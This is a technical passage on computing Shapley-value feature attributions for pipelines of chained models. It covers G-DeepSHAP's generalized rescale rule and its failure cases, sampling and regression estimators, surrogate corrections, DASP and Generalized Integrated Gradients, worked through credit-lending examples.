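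Captum attaches some of its rules to PyTorch's layer objects, so those rules don't apply to operations that the code calls directly as functions, such as an exponential. The 2026 source handles many of these direct calls separately. Without a rule, the backward pass uses the ordinary gradient. For the product $x_1x_2$ with the explicand (1, 1) and a baseline of zeros, that would give attributions of 1 and 1, which sum to twice the change in output.

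DeepExplainer, SHAP's version of DeepLIFT, averages attributions over a set of background samples, as G-DeepSHAP does, instead of using the mean baseline of the 2017 method. SHAP's *PyTorch Deep Explainer MNIST example* applies it to a network with convolution, max pooling, ReLU and dropout layers. According to comments in Captum's code, DeepExplainer also averages over the two orders for products and quotients.

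For transformers and other networks with less common layers, users of either library should compare the sum of the attributions with the change in output for a few explicands and baselines. A mismatch well beyond rounding error suggests that some operation has no suitable rule. A matching sum is weaker evidence that the attributions are correct, since the rescale rule also gave the right sum in the three-input example. For a small network, or a single block with few inputs, users can also compute the exact values by evaluating every coalition.

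## Carrying attributions from one model to the next

DeepLIFT's chain rule multiplies multipliers along the paths through a network, and it also works when the steps on a path are whole models instead of single units. Chen and colleagues call this extension the *generalized rescale rule*. Each model can use the attribution method that suits it, and only a list of multipliers has to be passed back to the model before it. Averaging the results over many baselines gives G-DeepSHAP.

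### The calculation for one baseline

Let $f_i$ be the composition of the first $i$ components, so that $f_i(x^e)$ and $f_i(x^b)$ are the outputs of component $h_i$ for the explicand and the baseline. Component $h_i$ has $m_i$ inputs and $o_i$ outputs, and the last component, $h_k$, has a single output.

1. Run the pipeline on the explicand and on the baseline, and keep every value that passes between components.
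2. Attribute the last component's output to its own inputs. This gives a column $\psi^k$ of $m_k$ numbers.
3. Divide each of these numbers by the change in the intermediate value to which it belongs. The results are the multipliers. If a value did not change, set its multiplier to zero.
4. Go to the component before and attribute each of its outputs to its inputs. This gives a matrix $\Phi_i$ with $m_i$ rows, one per input, and $o_i$ columns, one per output.
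5. Multiply the matrix by the column of multipliers to get $\psi^i$, which has one number for each of that component's inputs.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the first component. The column $\psi^1$ contains the attributions for the original features.

In symbols, steps 3 to 5 are

$$\psi^i = \Phi_i\,\Bigl(\psi^{i+1} \oslash \bigl(f_i(x^e) - f_i(x^b)\bigr)\Bigr),$$

where $\oslash$ divides element by element. The shapes fit because $m_{i+1} = o_i$.

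The last step is to average $\psi^1$ over the baselines. The divisions have to come before the averaging because differences from the baselines can cancel. For example, if an applicant has a credit score of 580 and two baseline applicants have 720 and 440, the applicant differs from each baseline by 140 points, but the average difference is zero, and we can't divide by zero.

Chen and colleagues use these methods for the components:

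| Component | Method | Exact for the component by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Coefficient times change | Yes |
| Tree or sum of trees | Interventional TreeSHAP with one baseline | Yes |
| Neural network | DeepLIFT with the rescale rule | Not in general |

Other methods can take their place. In their workshop paper, Chen and colleagues suggest DASP for neural networks, a slower approximation that replaces each unit's value with a probability distribution. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019) introduced DASP in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values Approximation*.

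Any attribution method has to explain the number that the next model receives. TreeSHAP usually explains a boosted classifier's log-odds. If the next model takes a probability, the conversion from log-odds to probability is one more component with a single input. Its multiplier is the change in probability divided by the change in log-odds. For example, if the log-odds go from −2 to 0, the probability goes from 0.12 to 0.50, so the multiplier is about 0.19.

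We rarely need to build the whole matrix. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, a neural network turns an image of 784 pixels into 100 numbers, which feed a boosted tree model. The network's matrix would have 78,400 entries for each baseline, but DeepLIFT can compute $\psi^1$ in one backward pass if it starts from the 100 multipliers instead of a single output. For a tree component with several outputs, we can multiply each output's leaf values by its multiplier and run TreeSHAP once on the sum.

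### Features that skip a stage

Features that go straight to a later model need no special case, because we treat them as passing through the earlier component unchanged. The matrix column for such a feature has the feature's change in that feature's row and zeros elsewhere. Step 3 divides the feature's credit by this change and step 5 multiplies by it again, so the credit stays the same.

Chen and colleagues' lending experiment has this structure. It uses 22 features from home-equity credit applications. Three go into a boosted tree model that stands in for a fraud score, and nine go into a neural network that stands in for a credit score. The bank's model, also a boosted tree model, takes the two scores and the other ten features. The first stage therefore has a matrix with 22 rows and 12 columns. The fraud column has entries in three rows, the credit column in nine, and each remaining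 column in one.

The worked tree from the section on exact attributions is a smaller case. It takes a score $s$ and a feature $x_3$, and for a baseline of zeros it gave $s$ a credit of 7 and $x_3$ a credit of 3. Now let the score come from a linear model, $s = 2x_1 + x_2$. The explicand has $x_1 = x_2 = x_3 = 1$, so $s$ still goes from 0 to 3. The multipliers are 7/3 for the score and 3 for $x_3$, and the last step is

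$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0\\ 1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 7/3\\ 3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 14/3\\ 7/3\\ 3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rule gives 4.67 to $x_1$, 2.33 to $x_2$ and 3 to $x_3$. The exact values are 4, 4 and 2, as in the example of a tree that feeds a tree. The two pipelines are the same function of these inputs, because the score exceeds 2 only if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1. All three attributions are wrong, but they add up to 10, as they should.

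### Why the attributions add up

Let $\Delta_{ij}$ be the change in output $j$ of component $i$. If the component's own method satisfies efficiency, column $j$ of $\Phi_i$ sums to $\Delta_{ij}$. Adding up all the entries of $\psi^i$ therefore gives

$$\sum_{a} \psi^i_a = \sum_j \Delta_{ij}\,\frac{\psi^{i+1}_j}{\Delta_{ij}} = \sum_j \psi^{i+1}_j.$$

The attributions at each stage have the same total as those at the next stage. The last stage's attributions sum to the change in the pipeline's output, so the attributions at every earlier stage do too.

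The cancellation in the middle fails if $\Delta_{ij}$ is zero. The multiplier is then zero by convention, and any credit that value $j$ received from the later models disappears. Chen and colleagues make this cancellation without comment in their published proof. The proof also has to assume that no method gives credit to an input with the same value for the explicand and the baseline.

All three methods give zero attribution to an input whose value equals its baseline. The linear formula and DeepLIFT both multiply by the input's change, which is zero. TreeSHAP with one baseline returns exact Shapley values. These satisfy the axiom that Chen and colleagues call missingness, which gives zero attribution to any input that never changes the output. The axiom applies here because switching an input to a value it already has never changes the output.

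The assumption matters when an analyst uses another attribution method. Chen and colleagues write that their rule works with any method that satisfies efficiency, and they give integrated gradients as an example. That method is safe because it also multiplies by the change in each input, so an unchanged input gets no credit. But suppose an analyst uses a method that splits credit evenly among correlated inputs, and an unchanged input gets 4 of a total of 10. The method satisfies efficiency on its own, but only 6 would reach the original features.

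### Attributions for the intermediate values

The intermediate columns are also useful, because $\psi^i$ divides the prediction among the inputs of component $i$, treating everything from that component onward as the model. The rule already computes them, whereas a method that treats the pipeline as a black box would need a separate run for each stage.

In their preprint, Chen and colleagues use propagated attributions to examine a stacked ensemble. They used US health survey data collected between 1999 and 2014 to train five neural networks to predict death. They then combined the five predictions in three ways: an average, a logistic regression, and a boosted tree model. The boosted trees performed best, followed by the logistic regression, the average, and the individual networks.

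The intermediate attributions showed how each combination used the networks. The logistic regression relied mainly on the two best-performing networks and gave little weight to two of the others. In the tree model, a high prediction from one of those two best-performing networks lowered the combined prediction. Chen and colleagues point out that attributions for the original features would not have revealed this.

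I would be careful with the last finding. Five networks trained for the same task probably make similar predictions, but the calculation combines one network's prediction for the explicand with the others' predictions for a baseline. Such combinations may be rare in the data, and the trees' outputs for them could be an accident of training.

### A linear stand-in for the later models

In the workshop paper, Chen and colleagues write that passing nonlinear attributions back linearly "is clearly an approximation". But the calculation takes only about as long as a backward pass, and the attributions add up to the right total. Ancona and colleagues objected that fast Shapley approximations for neural networks rest on strong assumptions of linearity, and they knew of no exhaustive test of how accurate these approximations are.

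For two components, we can say exactly what the assumption is. Let $M_j$ be the multiplier for intermediate value $j$, and suppose the first component's attributions are exact. The rule adds them up with the weights $M_j$. Shapley values of a weighted sum are the weighted sums of the Shapley values, so the result is the exact answer for a different pipeline, in which a linear function with slopes $M_j$ replaces the second model. In the example, this stand-in is $\tfrac73 s + 3x_3$. It agrees with the tree for the explicand and the baseline, but not for the hybrids:

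| Features present | Score | Tree's output | Stand-in's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 2 | 0 | 4.67 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0 | 2.33 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| x₁, x₂ | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| x₁, x₃ | 2 | 0 | 7.67 |
| x₂, x₃ | 1 | 0 | 5.33 |
| All | 3 | 10 | 10 |

The errors in the attributions are the Shapley values of the gap between the last two columns. The gap is zero in the first and last rows, so the errors sum to zero across the features, and checking the sum of the attributions can't detect them.

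The table also shows why the credit for $x_3$ is wrong, even though $x_3$ enters the tree directly and its credit there was exact. TreeSHAP compared only two scores, 0 and 3. When $x_1$ has switched and $x_2$ has not, the score is 2, and switching $x_3$ has no effect. Because the tree-level calculation leaves out this case, it counts the score as already high in too many of the orders, as in the earlier example of a tree that feeds a tree. No later step changes the credit of a feature that skips the first model, so the credit for $x_3$ remains 3.

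A credit of 3 would be correct if $x_1$ and $x_2$ always switched one right after the other. Averaging over only those orders gives the Owen values, which here are 3.5, 3.5 and 3. One could defend them as an explanation for an applicant, since they treat the credit score as a unit. But the rule doesn't produce them either, because it divides the score's 7 points in the ratio 2 to 1, following the linear model's weights. The tree gives no credit for a score of 2, so both features are equally necessary.

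Now suppose the credit bureau applies the cutoff itself and sends the bank a yes/no flag for $s > 2$. The prediction is still the same function of the features. The flag gets a credit of 7 for a change of 1, and each of its two features has an exact attribution of 0.5, so the rule now returns the Owen values. If someone merges everything into a single tree, TreeSHAP returns the exact values.

| Where the pipeline is divided | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
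|---|---|---|---|
| After the score | 4.67 | 2.33 | 3 |
| After the cutoff | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Nowhere (one tree) | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Attributions passed between models therefore depend on internal structure, just as those passed between the layers of a network do. In lending, the reasons an applicant receives could depend on what the bureau happens to sell.

### When the rule is exact

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that exact Shapley values are NP-hard to compute in general. They are intractable even for a linear score followed by one split, so we can't expect any fast rule to be exact for every pipeline. The generalized rescale rule is exact in three useful cases.

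**When all components are linear,** the stand-in is the real model. In the workshop paper, Chen and colleagues reach the rule from this case: a feature's attribution is its change multiplied by the sum, over all paths to the output, of the product of the weights along each path. The preprint proves this for a series of any length, but the proof divides each change by itself and so assumes that none is zero.

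That assumption can lead to wrong attributions. Take $s = x_1 - x_2$, followed by a model that returns $3s$, with the explicand (1, 1) and a baseline of zeros. The exact attributions are 3 and −3. But $s$ is 0 for both the explicand and the baseline, so its attribution and multiplier are zero, and the rule returns 0 and 0. For linear models, we can fix this by using the coefficient, here 3, as the multiplier, without dividing.

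In some pipelines, only the last component is linear and the attributions for the others are exact, as in a weighted sum of several boosted tree models. Chen and colleagues add up the members' attributions with the same weights, which avoids the division and the problem with zero. If some of the members are neural networks, DeepLIFT's errors remain, but combining the attributions adds no further error.

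**Each upstream component transforms a single feature**, for example by taking the logarithm of income or replacing age with an age band. Across all the hybrids, each transformed feature can take only two values, the explicand's and the baseline's. Every coalition of features therefore corresponds to one coalition of transformed values, so exact attributions for the later model are also exact for the pipeline. Division by zero does no harm here, because a feature has no effect on the output if its transformed value is the same for the explicand and the baseline.

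This last case also requires each feature to feed only one intermediate value. Suppose a first stage turns $x_1$ into two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_1^2$, and passes on $x_2$ unchanged. The second model multiplies the three numbers. With an explicand of ones and a baseline of zeros, each of the three gets a third of the credit, so the rule gives 2/3 to $x_1$ and 1/3 to $x_2$. The exact values are 1/2 each, because $x_1$ and $x_1^2$ always change together and count as one feature. One-hot encoding, which turns one categorical feature into several yes/no columns, can cause the same error when the columns' attributions are added up, even though the total for the pipeline is still right.

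### Large credit for a small change

The errors so far have been moderate, but they can be much larger if the upstream attributions nearly cancel. Suppose the first model computes $s = x_1 - x_2$, and a tree outputs 1 if $s$ exceeds 0.005 and 0 otherwise. The explicand is (1.00, 0.99) and the baseline is (0, 0).

The score rises from 0 to 0.01, and the rule attributes the whole change in output, from 0 to 1, to the score. The score's multiplier is therefore 1/0.01 = 100. The linear model attributes a change in score of 1.00 to $x_1$ and −0.99 to $x_2$, so the rule gives them 100 and −99. But $x_1$ raises the output from 0 to 1 whether it switches first or second, and $x_2$ never changes the output, so the exact values are 1 and 0.

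This error is easy to notice when the output is between 0 and 1, because no exact Shapley value can then be larger than 1. Log-odds have no such limit, so a more general warning sign is a large ratio of the sum of the absolute upstream attributions to the absolute change in the intermediate value. This ratio is 1 if all the attributions have the same sign, however small the change is. Here it is 1.99/0.01, or 199, so the rule turns one unit of credit into attributions whose absolute values add up to 199.

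Inside a neural network, the activation function usually limits the size of the multiplier. A ReLU's output never changes by more than its input, so its multiplier lies between 0 and 1, and a sigmoid's is at most 1/4. A tree's multiplier has no such bound, because the tree's output can jump between two input scores that are arbitrarily close.

For small changes, DeepLIFT uses the gradient instead of the ratio, but this doesn't work for trees either. A tree's gradient is zero except at its thresholds, where it doesn't exist. In the example, using zero would make both attributions 0 and leave the whole change in output unexplained. Anyone who adds a tolerance for small changes to the generalized rule should therefore check that the attributions still sum to the change in output.

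### No credit for changes that cancel

If the upstream contributions cancel exactly, the rule fails in the opposite way. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ can be split into two components, the subtraction and the ReLU. The difference is 0 for both the explicand (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), so the rule sets its multiplier to zero and gives neither feature any credit.

The exact values are 0.5 and −0.5. If $x_1$ switches first, it raises the output to 1, and $x_2$ then brings it back to 0. If $x_2$ switches first, neither switch has any effect. The attributions of zero add up to the correct total of zero, so the efficiency check does not detect this failure either.

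The gradient doesn't help here. A ReLU has no derivative at 0, so software has to assign one. Assigning 0 gives attributions of 0 and 0 again, and assigning 1 gives 1 and −1. A multiplier of 0.5 would be right, but it can't be determined from the two values that the rule compares, which are both 0.

This could hide the most useful part of the explanation from an applicant. Suppose missed payments lowered someone's credit score by 60 points compared with a baseline applicant, and a long credit history raised it by 60. The two applicants' scores are then equal, so the rule attributes nothing to either the missed payments or the long history.

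Exact ties are rare when the intermediate value is continuous, but many pipelines pass coarser values between models. Credit scores are whole numbers, a small tree has only a few possible outputs, and a ReLU feature is often zero for both the explicand and the baseline.

### What averaging over baselines repairs

The averaging theorem guarantees that exact attributions for single baselines average to exact interventional values. It does not cover approximate attributions. The error in their average is the average of their individual errors, which can cancel only if they have different signs.

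In the ReLU example they can. Replace the baseline (0, 0) with two baselines close to it:

| Baseline | Rule | Exact |
|---|---|---|
| (0.01, 0) | 0.99, −1 | 0.495, −0.505 |
| (0, 0.01) | 0, 0 | 0.495, −0.495 |
| Average | 0.495, −0.5 | 0.495, −0.5 |

For one baseline the difference starts just above zero, where the ReLU's slope is 1, and for the other it starts just below zero, where the slope is 0. The rule is wrong by about 0.5 both times, in opposite directions, so the average is exact. This requires baselines on both sides in the right proportions. If most baselines have a slightly higher difference than the explicand, the average stays close to 1 and −1.

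In the tree example, averaging helps for another reason. Let the baselines be all eight combinations of zeros and ones, and keep the explicand (1, 1, 1):

| Baseline (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Rule | Exact |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 4.67, 2.33, 3 | 4, 4, 2 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 6.67, 3.33, 0 | 5, 5, 0 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 7, 0, 3 | 7, 0, 3 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 10, 0, 0 | 10, 0, 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0, 7, 3 | 0, 7, 3 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 0, 10, 0 | 0, 10, 0 |
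| (1, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 6 | 0, 0, 6 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Average | 3.54, 2.83, 1.88 | 3.25, 3.25, 1.75 |

The rule is exact for six of the eight baselines because, in each of them, at most one of the score's two inputs differs from the explicand, as in the third exact case above. For the other two baselines, the rule attributes too much to $x_1$ and too little to $x_2$. Averaging over all eight reduces these errors but doesn't cancel them, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ still don't receive the equal attributions they should.

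The dilution will usually be weaker in practice. When a credit score has nine continuous inputs, the sample being explained differs from almost every baseline in several of them, so few baselines would fall into the exact case.

Very large errors are more likely to remain noticeable after averaging. If one baseline in 1,000 produces attributions of 100 and −99, it adds 0.1 and −0.099 to the averages instead of the correct 0.001 and 0. If the change in score were ten times smaller, the error could be about ten times as large, provided the tree still has a threshold between the two scores. Checking the spread of the single-baseline attributions before averaging would reveal such cases.

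Using more baselines does not remove the bias. If we sampled thousands of rows from the eight combinations, the attributions for the tree example would settle at 3.54, 2.83 and 1.88. Chen and colleagues' advice to repeat an explanation with fresh baselines is a good test of whether the sample is large enough, but it does not detect bias, because a biased average can be as stable as an exact one. Measuring the bias requires an estimate of the Shapley values for the pipeline as a whole.

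## Estimating Shapley values for the whole pipeline

The most direct way to estimate Shapley values for a pipeline is to treat the whole pipeline as a single function and run it on hybrid inputs. This takes many more runs than the generalized rescale rule, but the error shrinks as we add runs, whereas the rule's bias stays the same.

### Sampling the orders

*Permutation sampling* averages each feature's marginal effect over a random sample of orders instead of all of them. For each sampled order, we start from the baseline, switch the features to the explicand's values one at a time and run the pipeline after each switch. The change in output is one observation of the switched feature's marginal effect, so each order gives one observation per feature.

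In the worked pipeline from the last section, a linear score $s = 2x_1 + x_2$ and the feature $x_3$ feed a small tree. With an explicand of ones and a baseline of zeros, there are six possible orders:

| Order | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| x₂, x₁, x₃ | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| x₂, x₃, x₁ | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| x₃, x₂, x₁ | 10 | 0 | 0 |
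| Average | 4 | 4 | 2 |

In four of the six orders, one feature gets the whole 10, so a single order gives a poor estimate. The standard deviation across orders is about 4.5 for $x_1$ and $x_2$ and 2.8 for $x_3$. Averaging $N$ random orders divides these by $\sqrt N$, so halving the error takes four times as many orders.

The rescale rule gave 4.67, 2.33 and 3, and the squares of its three errors sum to 4.2. Sampling $N$ orders has an expected sum of squared errors of $48/N$, so it is more accurate on average from 12 orders onward. With 1,200 orders, this expected sum falls to 0.04, while the rule's sum stays at 4.2. For three features we would list all six orders, but the same trade-off applies to pipelines with too many features to list every order. If the rule's errors were a tenth as large, sampling would need about 1,140 orders to match it, so propagation can be hard to improve on where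 its bias is small.

With sampling, we can also calculate a standard error from the spread of the observations. Propagation has no equivalent, so one way to check a propagated attribution is to run a sampler on a few explicands with the same baselines. A difference of several standard errors between the two results is good evidence of bias.

### Counting the runs

With many baselines, we can use a different one for each feature order instead of repeating the whole sampling procedure for every baseline. The average is still an unbiased estimate of the interventional value. IME, which Štrumbelj and Kononenko introduced in 2010, samples each feature separately, as Lundberg and Lee point out. Each observation takes two model runs, one just before that feature switches and one just after.

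The run counts below are for one applicant in the lending pipeline, with 22 features and 1,000 baselines. They include one run for the applicant's own prediction where the method needs it.

| Method | Setting | Pipeline runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact enumeration | All coalitions with every baseline | 4.2 billion |
| KernelSHAP | 880 coalitions, each averaged over every baseline | 881,001 |
| Permutation sampling | 10 orders per baseline | 211,001 |
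| IME | 1,000 observations per feature | 44,000 |
| Permutation sampling | 1 order per baseline | 22,001 |
| G-DeepSHAP | Every baseline once | 1,001, plus 1,000 backward calculations |

Some of these runs don't need to evaluate the whole pipeline. The credit-score network uses nine of the 22 features, so along any one order its output can change only nine times. If we store its last output, we can skip the network for the other 13 switches.

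Images require much more computation. To get reference values for 50 handwritten digits of 784 pixels each, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* used about 6 million evaluations of a small network, which took around four hours.

### Fitting a linear function to coalitions

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, turns the estimation into a regression. Each row of data is a coalition, with a 1 for each present feature and a 0 for each absent one, and the target is the pipeline's output. We fit a linear function by weighted least squares, requiring its coefficients to add up to the change in output between baseline and explicand. For $m$ features, the weight of a coalition $S$ is

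$$\pi(S) = \frac{m-1}{\binom{m}{|S|}\,|S|\,(m-|S|)}.$$

If the regression includes every coalition, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values, even if the linear function fits the outputs badly. In the worked pipeline, the six coalitions other than the empty and full ones each have a weight of 1/3, and the fitted coefficients are 4, 4 and 2. The fitted function predicts 4 when only $x_1$ is present, but the pipeline outputs 0. The rescale rule computes the slopes of its linear approximation from only the baseline and the explicand, whereas KernelSHAP also uses the pipeline's outputs for the hybrids between them.

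With 22 features, each one-feature coalition has a weight of 1/22, while each of the 705,432 coalitions of 11 features has a weight of about 1 in 4 million. KernelSHAP therefore samples mostly very small and very large coalitions. Lundberg and Lee found that KernelSHAP needed fewer runs than sampling each feature separately, because each run helps estimate all the attributions.

Estimating Shapley values by regression on a sample of coalitions can be slightly biased. Chen and colleagues report in their survey that the original version's bias vanishes as the sample grows, and that its estimates already appear unbiased with a moderate number of samples. Another version is provably unbiased, but Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) note in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* that attempts to remove the bias have generally increased the variance greatly.

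*Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) introduces Leverage SHAP, which improves the choice of coalitions by sampling them according to their leverage scores. Each coalition is a row in the Shapley regression, and its leverage score measures how distinctive that row is, and so how much the regression can depend on it. The paper derives a simple formula for the scores, so we can sample without listing all $2^m$ rows. It also proves that a number of coalitions nearly proportional to the number of features is enough for an accurate approximation.

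### Trees as surrogates

We could also approximate the pipeline by fitting a boosted tree model, rather than a linear function, to the same rows of ones and zeros. The leaf formula gives the tree model's exact Shapley values, with all ones as the explicand and all zeros as the baseline. These values are exact only for the surrogate, so we still have to deal with the difference between it and the pipeline.

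Witter and colleagues do this by estimating the Shapley values of the difference. If $v(S)$ is the pipeline's output for a coalition and $u(S)$ the surrogate's, then $\phi_i(v) = \phi_i(u) + \phi_i(v-u)$, because Shapley values of a sum are sums of Shapley values. Regrouping the Shapley formula by coalition gives each $S$ a coefficient

$$c_i(S) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{(|S|-1)!\,(m-|S|)!}{m!} & \text{if } i \in S,\\[2ex] -\dfrac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!} & \text{if } i \notin S.\end{cases}$$

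If $T$ is a sample of coalitions and $P(S)$ the probability of drawing $S$, the estimate is

$$\tilde\phi_i = \phi_i(u) + \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{S\in T} \frac{c_i(S)}{P(S)}\,\bigl[v(S)-u(S)\bigr].$$

Suppose a surrogate for the worked pipeline outputs 10 if all three features are present and 0 otherwise. The leaf formula gives each feature 3.33. The surrogate is wrong only for the coalition of $x_1$ and $x_2$, where the pipeline outputs 4. That coalition's coefficients for the three features are 1/6, 1/6 and −1/3. Multiplying them by the error of 4 gives a full correction of 0.67, 0.67 and −1.33, so the corrected attributions are 4, 4 and 2.

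In a large pipeline, we can only estimate the correction. If we draw uniformly from the eight coalitions here, each draw has a 7/8 chance of contributing nothing and a 1/8 chance of contributing eight times the correction, so the estimate is right on average but noisy. The noise depends on the surrogate's errors, not on the size of the pipeline's outputs, so if the surrogate fits well, the correction is small and we can estimate it fairly precisely.

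The correction is unbiased only if we estimate it from coalitions that we did not use to fit the surrogate. Trees can fit their training data closely, so their errors on it are too small. Witter and colleagues use *cross-fitting* to avoid wasting data. They divide the sample into ten parts, fit a surrogate to nine of them, estimate the correction from the tenth, and repeat until each part has been used for correction once. The version without cross-fitting ran 2.6 to 9.9 times as fast with trees, but its error was typically 1.8 times as large.

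They tested the estimators on eight datasets with one baseline and 40 model runs per feature. The errors below are sums of squared errors divided by the sum of the squared true values, averaged over the datasets:

| Estimator | Relative squared error |
|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.00148 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00088 |
| Linear surrogate with correction | 0.00054 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.00046 |
| Tree surrogate with correction | 0.00014 |

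When we take square roots, these errors are between about 1% and 4% of the overall size of the attributions. By the same measure, the rescale rule's error in the worked pipeline is 34% with one baseline and 11% when we average over all eight, though we built that pipeline to make the errors visible.

The ranking is less certain than the table suggests. The models being explained were neural networks for datasets with fewer than 30 features and random forests for the rest, and a tree surrogate should imitate random forests well. With only a few runs, the tree surrogate did worse than KernelSHAP because it had too little data for a good fit.

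ProxySHAP, for which Thies and colleagues extended the leaf formula to interactions, also corrects a tree surrogate in this way. Across 54 datasets of tables, images, text and graphs, it had lower errors than the earlier interaction methods, with both few and many runs. Its errors were also lower on models that are not tree-based.

The correction reliably improved ProxySHAP's estimates for single features but sometimes worsened those for interactions, because the bound on the correction's variance grows as $m^{k-1}$ for groups of $k$ features. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features, or when the number of sampled coalitions is much larger than $m^{k-1}$. In a test on pairs of image patches and words, the correction made the calculation take about ten times as long without improving the result. Thies and colleagues also reuse the same coalitions for fitting and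 correction, so their estimates are biased, although they converge to the exact values.

Fitting a surrogate to $n$ coalitions takes time roughly proportional to $n\log n$, and extracting an attribution takes one pass over the leaves. In most pipelines, running the models will take longer than either. In a 2026 paper on causal Shapley values, R. Teal Witter and colleagues still treat corrected surrogates and Leverage SHAP as the best general-purpose estimators. Witter is also an author of the ProxySHAP paper and the original surrogate paper, so an independent comparison would be useful.

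### Passing distributions through a network

DASP (Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation) also averages over coalitions, but without running a neural network on each one. Ancona and colleagues group the coalitions by size. For feature $i$ and size $k$, they estimate the network's average output over all coalitions of $k$ other features, with and without $i$. The difference between the two averages is the feature's average marginal effect at that size, and averaging over all sizes gives the Shapley value.

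The averages come from probability distributions:

1. Start with a weighted sum in the first layer and a baseline of zeros. If the $n$ other features contribute terms with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, a random choice of $k$ of them has a sum with mean $k\mu$ and variance $k\sigma^2(n-k)/(n-1)$. Treat this sum as normally distributed.
2. Pass the mean and variance through each layer. Weighted sums and ReLUs have exact formulas for normally distributed inputs, and max pooling has an approximate one.
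3. Read off the mean of the network's output, and repeat the calculation with feature $i$ added.

For the single unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - x_3)$ with the explicand (2, 1, 2), these formulas give 1.41, 0.87 and −1.15. The exact values are 1.33, 0.83 and −1.17, and the rescale rule gives 2, 1 and −2. DASP is much closer to the exact values, but its attributions sum to 1.13 instead of 1, so it does not guarantee efficiency. The normal approximation is crude with only two other features and should improve with more.

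Using every coalition size takes on the order of $m^2$ passes, or more than 600,000 for 784 pixels, and each pass takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary one. Ancona and colleagues need fewer passes because they use only $K$ evenly spaced sizes. Ten sizes would take on the order of 7,840 passes.

For a network that rates the severity of Parkinson's disease from 18 features, DASP's estimates on 100 test samples were closer to the exact Shapley values than those of DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and the other biased methods, even when DASP used few coalition sizes. Sampling methods eventually became more accurate than DASP but needed many more evaluations. DASP also outperformed the recommended combination of rescale and RevealCancel in the DNA test from the DeepLIFT paper.

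DASP does not converge to the exact Shapley values even when it uses all the coalition sizes, because it treats the units within a layer as independent and their values as normally distributed. DASP also needs a probabilistic version of every layer. The published method covers neural networks, so in a mixed pipeline it could replace DeepLIFT for the network component, but the error from joining the components would remain.

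### Building the attributions into the model

*Shapley Explanation Networks* (2021) builds the explanation into the network's architecture instead of explaining a finished network. The network consists of small functions that each take a few inputs and output the Shapley values of those inputs. A function with four inputs has only 16 coalitions, so the network can evaluate all of them during an ordinary forward pass.

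A shallow network of this kind sums the outputs of its small functions to make a prediction, so adding up a feature's Shapley values across these functions gives that feature's exact value for the whole network. However, the network cannot represent interactions among more features than one function takes as inputs. Deep versions stack several such layers and can represent larger interactions, but combining the layers' values introduces the same kind of error as propagation. Chen and colleagues accordingly list the shallow version as unbiased and the deep version as biased in their survey.

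The attributions are available during training, so developers can also change the model by penalizing unwanted ones. But the method can't explain an existing pipeline. A bank would have to replace its boosted trees with networks of this type, and the credit bureau would have to do the same with its scoring model.

### Integrating along a path

Merrill, Ward and colleagues (2019) developed Generalized Integrated Gradients (GIG) for lending models that combine trees with neural networks. Ordinary integrated gradients can't handle these models because a tree's gradient doesn't capture the jumps in its output. GIG adds the missing credit at the thresholds where those jumps occur.

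GIG follows the straight line from the baseline to the explicand and finds every point where the line crosses a threshold in one of the trees. Between crossings, the pipeline's output changes smoothly, and GIG integrates the gradient as usual. At a crossing, the output may jump, and GIG attributes the jump to the feature whose threshold the line crossed. If the line crosses thresholds on several features at the same point, GIG divides the jump among those features using the Shapley weights.

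In *Introducing Generalized Integrated Gradients (GIG)*, Budzik applies the method to a credit-risk model in which a neural network combines four XGBoost models and two other neural networks. He was chief technology officer of Zest AI, the company that developed GIG. The article lists the most important features, such as the proportion of an applicant's income sources that are current, but has no exact values to compare the attributions with.

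GIG's guarantee depends on the order of the components. The proof by Merrill and colleagues requires every jump to occur at a fixed value of an original feature. This condition holds when trees take the original features and a smooth model combines their outputs, but not when a tree splits on a score from a linear model or a network, because many combinations of the original features give the same score. In the worked pipeline, the jump lies along the slanted line $2x_1 + x_2 = 2$. Merrill and colleagues suggest dividing credit according to the direction of such a boundary, but their proof does not cover this. GIG therefore has no guarantee for a network that extracts features for a boosted tree, or for a bank's tree model that uses a credit score.

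### A different target

Even where GIG is exact, its results are not Shapley values. Integrated gradients computes *Aumann–Shapley values*, which come from games with infinitely many players, each with a negligible effect. For a model, this amounts to dividing each feature's change into tiny steps and taking all the steps in random order. At any moment, each feature has completed about the same fraction of its change, so the input moves along a straight line. Baseline Shapley values instead come from changing each feature in a single step.

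Suppose a tree outputs 1 if $x_1$ exceeds 0.3 and $x_2$ exceeds 0.7, and 0 otherwise. With the baseline (0, 0) and the explicand (1, 1), both conditions are necessary and the Shapley values are 0.5 each. Along the straight line from the baseline to the explicand, $x_1$ passes its threshold first, but the output changes only when $x_2$ passes 0.7, so GIG gives all the credit to $x_2$. If we raise the threshold for $x_1$ to 0.8, all the credit moves to $x_1$, although both features are still necessary.

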